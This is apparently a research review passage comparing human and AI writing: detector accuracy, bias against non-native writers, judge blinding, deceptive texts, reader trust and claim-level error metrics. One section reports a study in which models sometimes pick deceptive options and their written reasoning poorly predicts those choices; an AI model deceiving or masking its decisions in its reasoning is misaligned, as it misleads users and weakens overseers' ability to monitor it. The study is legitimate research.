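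Some simple clues are real differences in style rather than artifacts of this kind. In three further collections of abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested, formatting barely helped, but a classifier using only words and word pairs scored at least 0.99. ChatGPT's abstracts differed from people's in average word length, for instance. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend that researchers publish the result of a simple surface-feature test with every new collection. A high score doesn't prove that the collection is flawed, but researchers can check whether the features behind it are artifacts.

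### Accuracy by length and register

Newer tests of commercial detectors match the human and AI texts more carefully. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) paired 1,992 human texts from before 2020 with texts of similar length and content by each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows results for two of the detectors they tested. False alarms are human texts labelled as AI, and misses are AI texts labelled as human, given as a range across the four models.

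| Text | Average words, people | False alarms, Pangram | False alarms, GPTZero | Misses, Pangram | Misses, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0–2% | 2–7% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0–1% | 0–4.5% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0–3.2% |

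Pangram and GPTZero both made more mistakes on short texts, but all the short texts were reviews, so we can't fully separate the effect of length from that of register. Cutting the same news articles to several lengths would be a better test. On texts under 50 words, the false alarm rate varied with the kind of text, reaching 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero.

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance because Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff for each detector and genre that best separated these same texts. With a single cutoff of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human texts as AI-written but missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI texts, depending on the model. The novels may also have been unusually easy to classify. The human excerpts came from books published before 2000, and some had no full stops, while the models wrote modern, punctuated prose.

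The research organization Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the other passages, some from a short prompt and some by imitating the style of one of these people after reading five of that person's passages.

Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors couldn't rely on them. It also shortened passages by GPT-5.5, which often ran to one and a half times the requested length. Some of the shortened passages ended mid-thought, which would have been a new clue, so Epoch AI also cut the last sentences of other passages.

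| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, false alarms | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a short prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitated blog posts, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Register made a large difference to detection only when the models imitated an author. Scientific writing may be the easiest for them to imitate because their default style is already formal and informative. But detectors caught nearly all the scientific passages written from a short prompt, so the example passages must have helped. Most of Originality.ai's false alarms, however, were in fiction (16 of 19).

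Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages. Even if the passages were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. Desai and colleagues' result for Gemini 4 Carbon, one false alarm in 9,687 human texts, gives much tighter limits for the kinds of text they used.

Detection is harder to judge when people and models both contribute to a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These are false alarms if the detector is meant to identify who did the research and wrote the draft, but not if it is meant to identify any use of AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread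 but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the label "AI". For GPTZero, also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results made false alarms about ten times as common.

People can also become good at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) concluded in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that these frequent users detect it accurately and robustly. According to eSchool News (2025), the test had five rounds of increasing difficulty, each with 30 human nonfiction articles and 30 AI articles of similar length and topic. Because the lengths were similar, readers probably did not succeed just by noticing which articles were longer, though the result may not carry over to fiction or short messages.

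Less experienced readers did worse on short texts. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023), 42 students read survey answers of around 60 words and correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote them 76% of the time. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to experience or length alone.

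### False alarms on non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, while making almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how they tested the cause. False alarms fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native essays, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

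*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin replied that its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The original comparison also involved writers of different ages and essays on different topics, which may have contributed to the gap.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after a professional editor corrected the English, so the author and content stayed the same. The table shows false alarms by five of the 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as free of AI text.

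| Detector | Original manuscript | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing reduced false alarms for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT, which we wouldn't expect if every detector penalized non-native English. The choice of detector therefore matters much more than the editing. False alarm rates near 100% probably reflect a cutoff that doesn't suit academic prose, and without manuscripts by native speakers we can't tell how much non-native writing adds to them. Park and colleagues also didn't test the leading commercial detectors.

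The pattern also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average *less* predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags predictable wording as machine-written should therefore be less likely to flag non-native writers of Czech than native ones.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector released in May 2026, as having fewer false alarms on non-native English than earlier versions. The 2023 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a leading detector would perform now. But Epoch AI's low rates come from well-known authors, so they are weak evidence about students writing in a second language.

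### Measuring the difference in style

A detector's accuracy shows that human and AI texts differ, but not how or by how much. Milička and colleagues measured both. They split human texts from many genres in two, gave a model the first 500 words of each to continue in the same style, and compared its continuation with the author's own. Both continuations follow the same opening, so neither has an advantage in topic or genre.

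The English analysis used six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber established in 1988 from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. Each dimension combines features that tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both raise a text's score for narrative style. Another dimension runs from involved writing, like a conversation, to informational writing, like a report.

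Human writers don't keep a perfectly constant style either. On average, the second parts of the human texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore scaled the model's gap on each dimension by the variation between consecutive human passages:

score = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

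In an invented example, the human second parts average 2 points on the involved dimension and the model's continuations average −10, a gap of 12 points. If the standard error for the two human parts is 0.4 points, the score is 12 / 0.4 = 30. Milička and colleagues combine a model's scores on all dimensions into one figure by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Scores of 30 and 40 on two dimensions, with 0 on the rest, would give 50.

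The base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English. Its total difference from human text was close to the difference between two parts of the same human text. Narrative style was fairly easy for the models to imitate. They had more trouble leaving things to context, and tended to spell out what a human writer would leave implicit. In Czech, even the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a total difference of almost 40, about as bad as the worst results in English.

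Because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, the same gap in style would give a higher score on this scale in a larger collection. This complicates the comparison between English and Czech. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would avoid the problem. Within one collection, however, the scores show which models come closest to human style and where the others differ.

### When judges can tell who wrote a text

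In studies of quality or persuasion, judges who recognize AI writing by its style may let their opinions about AI affect their ratings, even when researchers hide the source.

In a 2025 experiment reported in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how much such beliefs matter. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 rewrote his plain opening version in 30 of the same styles, such as science fiction or Cockney. The judges, 13 AI models and 556 people, chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version matched each style better. Each person judged five of the 30 styles. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

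| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on the same texts changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, and the true labels removed that preference. The swap affected AI judges two and a half times as much, so a study that uses models as judges needs to hide the source at least as carefully as one that uses people.

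The labels named Queneau, so the figure for people may partly reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test using only AI judges and the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect. The judges also had to say which text fitted a style, and beliefs about the author may have a stronger or weaker effect when people rate empathy or change their opinion on a policy.

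A rough estimate from these results is that failed blinding could erase most of GPT-4's lead. If readers saw no labels but guessed the source correctly 76% of the time, like Lebrun and colleagues' students, and a guess affected them as much as a label, they would choose GPT-4's version 0.76 × 47.8% + 0.24 × 61.5% = 51% of the time. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people are less sure of a guess than of a label.

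Any study with human judges can check for this problem by asking them to guess the source of each text. The question should come after all the ratings, so that it doesn't make them think about AI while they are rating. If they guess no better than chance, as in Si and colleagues' small test of rewritten research proposals, their beliefs about the source are unlikely to favor either side. If they do better, the researcher should take texts from the same source and compare the ratings from judges who guessed a person wrote them with the ratings from judges who guessed AI.

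Suppose human and AI texts are equally good, but judges give a text 4 points when they think a person wrote it and 3 when they think an AI did. If they guess correctly 75% of the time, the human texts average 3.75 points and the AI texts 3.25. Human writers seem to be half a point better, but the difference disappears when a researcher compares only texts that received the same guess.

In a study by Lebrun and colleagues, students first rated the quality of 20 answers. People had written half of them, and ChatGPT had written the other half, which a second program then reworded to avoid detection. The students learned only afterward that an AI had written some of the answers, and then guessed which ones. The quality ratings did not significantly predict whether a guess was correct, which suggests that beliefs about the source had little effect on the ratings.

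The longer a human answer was, the less often students recognized it as human, while length made almost no difference for the AI answers. Students may have taken longer answers as a sign of AI, but the study had only ten human answers, all between 47 and 76 words, so one or two unusual answers could have produced this pattern.

A difference in ratings between texts judges guess are AI-written and texts they guess are human-written is harder to interpret than no difference. Judges may guess "AI" because they already think a text is bad. Randomly assigning labels, as Haverals and Martin did, avoids this ambiguity because a judge's opinion of a text can't affect which label it receives.

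## False statements and honest choices by people and by models

Researchers who compare false texts by people and by models can mistake the habits of style that reveal an AI author for signs of dishonesty, especially if they have no true texts by the model.

### Reviews of hotels that ChatGPT never visited

*Linguistic Markers of Inherently False AI Communication and Intentionally False Human Communication* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compares hotel reviews by ChatGPT with true and deliberately false reviews by people. It calls ChatGPT's reviews inherently false because ChatGPT can't stay in a hotel. A companion study, *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023), takes its title from a ChatGPT review that praised the bed.

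The human reviews came from a collection that Cornell University researchers published in 2011. They took 400 real reviews of Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor and recruited 400 people to write one realistic, positive fake each, as Science News reported in *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*. For the companion study, Giorgi and colleagues added 400 reviews by ChatGPT, 20 for each of 20 hotels. They asked for positive reviews of 120 words, and the results averaged 137.

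Markowitz and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote more analytically than people, with more positive emotion and more adjectives, and that its reviews were harder to read. It is less clear whether the reviews were more descriptive. Giorgi and colleagues report more adjectives in one passage, but in another they call the reviews "less descriptive" than human lies. Adjectives are a rough measure of description, since "spacious" and "clean" fit almost any hotel.

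The extra emotion may come from the request for a positive review. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that AI text is usually more neutral than human text and that AI news articles contain less fear and anger. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) mentions a similar positive bias in the short replies that AI suggests in messaging. That bias appears even though the replies don't describe invented hotel stays, so a cheerful tone is weak evidence that a text is false.

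### The missing true review

ChatGPT's reviews differ from the true human reviews both because a model wrote them and because they are false. To separate these explanations, researchers would need true reviews by ChatGPT, which can't exist because ChatGPT has never stayed anywhere.

Giorgi and colleagues' results give some idea of which explanation matters more. They used programs trained mostly on social media posts to estimate 13 traits of each review's writer, such as age, personality and empathy. When ChatGPT wrote the review, these estimates describe only its wording. A classifier then used the estimates to tell two kinds of review apart. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random pair, one review of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

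| Reviews compared | Different source? | One true, one false? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's and people's true reviews | yes | yes | 0.966 |
| ChatGPT's and people's false reviews | yes | no | 0.925 |
| People's true and false reviews | no | yes | 0.678 |

Both sets of reviews are false, so falsehood can't explain the 0.925. If the classifier's scores roughly follow bell curves, 0.925 corresponds to a gap of about 2.0 standard deviations, compared with about 0.65 between people's true and false reviews. Most of the difference between ChatGPT's reviews and those of real guests therefore seems to come from whether a model or a person wrote them.

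The gap also changed with the model. Giorgi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 short reviews at a time and compared each trait's distribution with that in the true human reviews, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For empathy, the difference was 0.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.19 for GPT-4, close to the 0.16 between people's true and false reviews. The difference didn't shrink for every trait. Neither model had stayed in the hotels, so the drop in the empathy gap can't reflect a difference in truth.

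We still can't tell whether ChatGPT's wording changes when it writes something false. The existing reviews are consistent with its wording becoming vaguer or more emotional, but also with no change.

Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same facts. A sheet about a hotel, for example, might list room sizes, the price of breakfast and the level of street noise. People and models would each write two summaries of equal length, one that follows the sheet and one that contradicts it on randomly chosen points. The summaries would then cover all four combinations of source (person or model) and truth (true or false), as in research on false news.

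Suppose people mention eight concrete details per 100 words in true summaries and six in false ones, while the model mentions 12 and 11. The effect of falsehood is the change within each source, a drop of two details for people and one for the model. Comparing across sources could mislead, because the model's false summaries contain more detail than people's true ones and might therefore look honest. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues had a similar structure, since people and Claude both knew the right answer before arguing for or against it, but it measured persuasion.

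Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour (2025), in *Master of Deceit*, compared true and false texts by people and models, based on online reviews and interview transcripts. False texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were wordier and more formal than people's false texts, and referred less to other people. Models tend to be wordy and formal in general, so linking these features to falsehood requires comparing a model's false texts with its own true ones.

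The true texts by models need checking too. Trinh and colleagues gave the models personas to write as. If a model writes a persona's "honest" review of a purchase that the prompt didn't describe, it has invented that experience as well.

### Weak signs of lying in people's writing

Even with true texts by a model for comparison, the effect of falsehood on wording may be hard to find, because it is small in people. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on programs that detect human lies from text. The programs averaged 74.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The review also cites an earlier analysis in which single cues, based on counts of certain kinds of words, reached only 55.2%.

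Even the 74.4% may be too favorable. Only 12% of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy was also about five percentage points lower when researchers trained a program on one collection and tested it on another.

About a quarter of the reports used the Cornell hotel reviews or a later extension of them. Loconte and colleagues warn that these reviews may make detectors look better than they are. The true reviews came from TripAdvisor and the false ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so a program can partly succeed by recognizing where a review came from. This also affects the comparison with ChatGPT, because some of the 0.65-standard-deviation gap between people's true and false reviews may reflect the difference between travelers and paid workers.

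In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) avoided this problem by having the same person write both texts. In the newer of their two designs, each participant saw ten statements on factual questions, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, and picked the one they believed most strongly. They explained why they believed it, then wrote, in random order, a persuasive argument for it and one for the opposite statement. The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement it supported, whether or not that statement was factually correct.

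This produced 968 texts in German and 804 in English. None of the usual cues, such as fewer self-references or more negative emotion, correlated significantly with lying in either language, or in an earlier German collection. Programs that did well on other collections performed close to chance on these.

Velutharambath and colleagues also examined four older English collections. Some cues were significant there, but weak and inconsistent. Wording that a standard program scores as "authentic" was associated with truth in two collections of opinions, but with lying in one of everyday statements and one of personal plans. All of these texts involved low stakes, so lies told to the police or a court might leave clearer signs.

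People also often mix lies with truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025), 1,042 people wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident, and a second version with lies that would benefit them, such as exaggerated damage for a larger payout. On average, lies made up about a third of the second version. The best of eight programs, a version of Llama 3 trained on these texts, distinguished true accounts from partly false ones with 64% accuracy.

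The partly false accounts were slightly longer, averaging 145 words versus 132. Loconte and Kleinberg suggest that the task itself may explain this, because participants had to add details to gain an advantage. Someone told to hide an affair might instead write less. Depending on the instructions, greater length could therefore look like a sign of lying in one study and of honesty in another.

If people's lies have no consistent style, a researcher can't conclude from a model's more emotional or less personal text that it "writes like a liar." Style can also differ much more between sources than between truth and lies, so even a small mismatch in length or register could hide the effect of falsehood.

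### Scoring choices instead of text

Researchers can avoid these problems by scoring what a model chooses instead of how it writes. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Some dilemmas were new, and others came from an existing collection to which the researchers had added similar costs.

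The models chose between options A and B, which the researchers put in random order. In one condition, they measured the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" right after it read the dilemma. In the other, they measured the probabilities after the model had written out its reasoning, either in 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length. People labeled which option was deceptive, so no one had to judge the honesty of the model's prose.

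Yuan and colleagues tested six openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, along with Gemini 3 Flash. Without reasoning, the models favored the honest option about 80% of the time, though less strongly as its drawbacks grew. Reasoning made honest choices more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount made little difference.

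Different models changed their answers on different dilemmas. Among the dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one of two models from deception to honesty, it switched both in only 17% of them on average. The effect therefore depends more on the model than on some dilemmas being easy to resolve after a little thought.

The reasoning was a poor guide to the deceptive choices. Yuan and colleagues cut off the largest Gemma model's reasoning before it revealed the decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict that decision. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to choose honesty, but only 53% of the time when it chose deception. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, so a researcher scoring that text for honesty could easily have misjudged the choice that followed.

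Yuan and colleagues think honest answers are more stable inside the models. Deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, had the model answer again, or added random noise to its internal calculations. Some of this difference would occur for whichever answer a model gives most often. If a model answered at random and chose honesty 80% of the time, a second attempt would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers but only 20% of its honest ones. But each kind of reversal would affect 16% of all cases, so the overall share of honest answers would stay the same. This kind of randomness therefore can't explain why the models became more honest overall.

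### Do people become less honest when they think?

Yuan and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Capraro (2017) and by Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2019), in which time pressure made people more honest. They conclude that thinking has opposite effects on honesty in people and models. The evidence that reasoning affects the models is good, because the researchers compared each model with itself on the same dilemmas. The evidence for a contrast with people is much weaker, because it comes from experiments that used different tasks, stakes and ways of varying how much people or models thought.

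The human experiments used deception games, in which a player can typically earn money by misleading another player. The models gave advice about imaginary situations, so they had no money at stake and deceived nobody when they chose the dishonest option. A closer human comparison would ask people what a friend should do, since people may recommend more honesty to others than they practice when their own money is at stake.

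Reasoning in a model also differs from extra time for a person. A person under time pressure still has a few seconds to think, and a person with more time may spend it thinking about something else. A model that reasons writes text and then uses it as part of the input for its answer. It also receives a different prompt. In the cases where reasoning changed an answer, the request to reason often changed it before the model wrote any reasoning, so the length of deliberation can't explain those changes.

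People who had to write down their reasons might also become more honest, because a selfish lie is harder to justify on paper. Researchers could test this by giving people and models both the dilemmas and a deception game. A random half of each group would answer immediately, and the other half would write four sentences first. Another group of people could wait for the same time without writing, to separate the effect of time from that of giving reasons. The contrast between people and models would be much more convincing if people became less honest on the same tasks where models became more honest.

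### What a choice still leaves open

When the answer is a single letter, its length, tone and vocabulary can't influence the score, but the wording and layout of the question still can. The models tended to favor whichever option came last, so without random ordering a model could have seemed more honest just because the honest option usually came second.

Incentives also differ between people and models. A person who lies in a game may gain money and risk guilt or embarrassment. A model gains nothing from the raise in the dilemma, but its developers trained it to give answers people approve of, which may favor honest advice. Equal rates of honest choices would therefore not show that people and models respond to the same pressures.

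The deceptive options also involve different kinds of behavior. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given meat to a vegetarian couple's child, and the parents ask who ate the chicken sandwich. Gemma recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, to protect the child from punishment and to keep a well-paid job. Another dilemma offers a choice between reporting a bug in an online game and using it to win. Using the bug is closer to cheating than to lying. Lying for money in a deception game differs from both.

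Velutharambath and colleagues define deception as making claims one doesn't believe. A model that advises someone to accept undeserved praise may be giving bad advice, but it hasn't told that person anything false. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation doesn't show what a model would do itself under pressure. Their results help judge the advice a model gives but are weak evidence about whether it would mislead a user about its own work.

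## Answer length, readers' trust and counts of errors

Readers often can't check an answer, so they judge its accuracy partly by how it looks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether longer explanations make a model's answers seem more accurate. In their main experiment on length, 179 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of the participants, 120 saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and the other 59 saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

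The models wrote nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

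Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the levels of certainty without regard to the model's own confidence, so wording such as "I am sure" gave readers no useful information. Another 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which readers never saw, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the wording matched these probabilities, participants' judgments improved.

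The participants knew little about the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time. Specialists might use the extra detail in a long explanation to catch a mistake. The long explanations also gave more reasons, so we can't tell whether the reasons or the number of words raised confidence.

These results complicate any study that asks readers how accurate a text seems. Suppose a person's brief answers and a model's long ones are each right 60% of the time, but readers estimate 60% for the person and 75% for the model. The model would look more accurate although it isn't. Researchers who want to compare accuracy need to check whether the statements are true. Those who want to know how many false beliefs each source would spread should include the extra trust, which is part of the total effect.

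### Later experiments on explanations and trust

Newer experiments confirm that explanations can increase misplaced trust, but provide less evidence about length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

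An earlier experiment suggests that the kind of text matters more than the amount. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its short explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. People who read ten Wikipedia passages, about 1,900 words, were right 54% of the time. Unlike ChatGPT's explanation, the passages didn't tell them what to conclude.

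Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, came closest to repeating the test of length with a newer model. They asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers of 42 to 150 words, and planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, but only 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. However, each question had an answer of only one length, and each length group averaged just over two faulty answers, so one easily spotted mistake could have produced this pattern.

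*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much they persuaded people. The study didn't vary length separately from personalization, so this is only weak evidence against length having an effect.

No one seems to have replicated this yet with explanations written by people. Steyvers and colleagues mention related research on peer review, in which longer reviews seemed more informative even when they contained no more information. Longer text may therefore also increase readers' trust when a person wrote it, but we don't know whether the effect is as large as it is for text written by a model. A direct test would show readers long and short explanations from both people and models.

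### Errors per answer, per word and per claim

Researchers can avoid the problem of readers' trust by checking the statements in an answer, but the result then depends on how they count errors. In an invented example, a person and a model answer the same question.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 300 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 4 | 24 |
| False claims | 1 | 3 |
| Errors per answer | 1 | 3 |
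| Errors per 100 words | 2 | 1 |
| Errors per claim | 25% | 12.5% |

The model makes three times as many errors per answer but half as many per claim. The count per answer matters most to someone who will act on the whole answer, such as a patient following a list of instructions. The rate per claim is more useful to someone looking for a single fact.

Counting errors per word is harder to justify. If the model spread the same 24 claims over 600 words, its error rate would halve even though it had corrected nothing. Dividing by length also doesn't always remove the effect of length. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared citations in Wikipedia with those in the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia. Wikipedia had more citations per 1,000 words (34.0 against 21.8), but its longer articles tended to have fewer per word than its shorter ones. A comparison per 1,000 words can therefore depend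 on which articles the researchers choose.

Some studies only record whether an answer contains any error at all. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tested models on questions about the environmental impact of products, found at least one incorrect or misleading statement in 37.2% of answers. This measure is hard on long answers. If each claim has probability *p* of being false and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

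1 − (1 − p)^n

With the error rates in the example, this gives 68% for the person's four claims and 96% for the model's 24. To match the person's 68%, the model would need an error rate of about 4.7% per claim, less than a fifth of the person's rate.

Real models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports three measures for answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests, with web browsing enabled.

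| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

By OpenAI's figures, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim but slightly less accurate per answer. It also made more claims, which may explain the reversal, though both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

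In later releases, the share of claims that were false fell more than the share of answers containing an error. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. For GPT-5.5, the newsletter writer Karo Zieminski reports improvements of 23% per claim and 3% per answer, because the model put more facts into each answer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested on conversations in which users had already flagged false statements, which may give any new model a small advantage.

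### Extracting and checking claims

To calculate an error rate per claim, researchers must first decide what counts as one claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a typical automatic method.

A language model goes through the text one sentence at a time and lists the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It also receives up to three sentences before each one and one sentence after, so that it can replace words such as "she" with a name. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. For example, it should extract the opening date and the number of patients, but not the praise, from "The clinic opened in 1987 and now treats 4,000 patients a year, which is wonderful".

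The program then enters each claim into Google and collects up to ten results. It sends a second request to a language model to check whether these results support the claim. Every part of the claim needs support, so a claim with the right event but the wrong year fails.

How a program splits sentences into claims can change the error rate. Song and colleagues found that an older method, SAFE, turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including that it is a place and that it is a museum. Such splitting can count a single mistake several times, or lower the error rate by adding trivial true claims. If a program splits a model's long sentences more finely than a person's short ones, their error rates are not comparable.

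A claim counted as "unsupported" may still be true. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. The automatic score combines the last two groups. Unverifiable claims also far outnumbered false ones in *LLMpedia* (2026), an encyclopedia written by a model, where 68.4% of claims were true and 30.5% were unverifiable. A doctor's accurate observation from years of practice may be missing from the web and so count the same as an invented fact.

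Checkers also accept some false claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five wrong. After weighting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The errors were subtle, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. If people and models tend to make different kinds of mistakes, a checker may catch a larger share of errors from one than from the other.

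### Precision, recall and F1 at K

A writer can achieve a perfect error rate by making one safe claim. Many studies therefore combine accuracy with a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall at K, R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall, and supported claims beyond K earn no extra credit. Researchers need to set K because, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they usually can't list every fact an ideal answer should contain.

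The choice of K can change which answer ranks first. The table adds two hypothetical answers to the earlier ones, a short one with no errors and a long one in which a quarter of the claims are false. It counts every true claim as supported.

| Answer | Precision | F1 at K = 4 | F1 at K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 3 of 4 claims true | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Model, 21 of 24 claims true | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
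| Careful person, 4 of 4 claims true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Careless model, 18 of 24 claims true | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The careful person scores higher than the careless model at K = 4, but the model scores much higher at K = 12, even though it made six errors and the person made none. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in answers from all the models they tested. That is reasonable for comparing models, but in a comparison with people it would make the models' usual length the standard for a complete answer.

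Researchers can avoid this by deciding what readers need before seeing any answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against a list of relevant facts drawn from documents about the question. If people and models write from the same fact sheet, as in the proposed test with hotel summaries, the sheet can serve as the list. Recall then gives credit only for facts on the list, whereas recall at K gives equal credit for any true claim.

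### Refusals, hedges and vague statements

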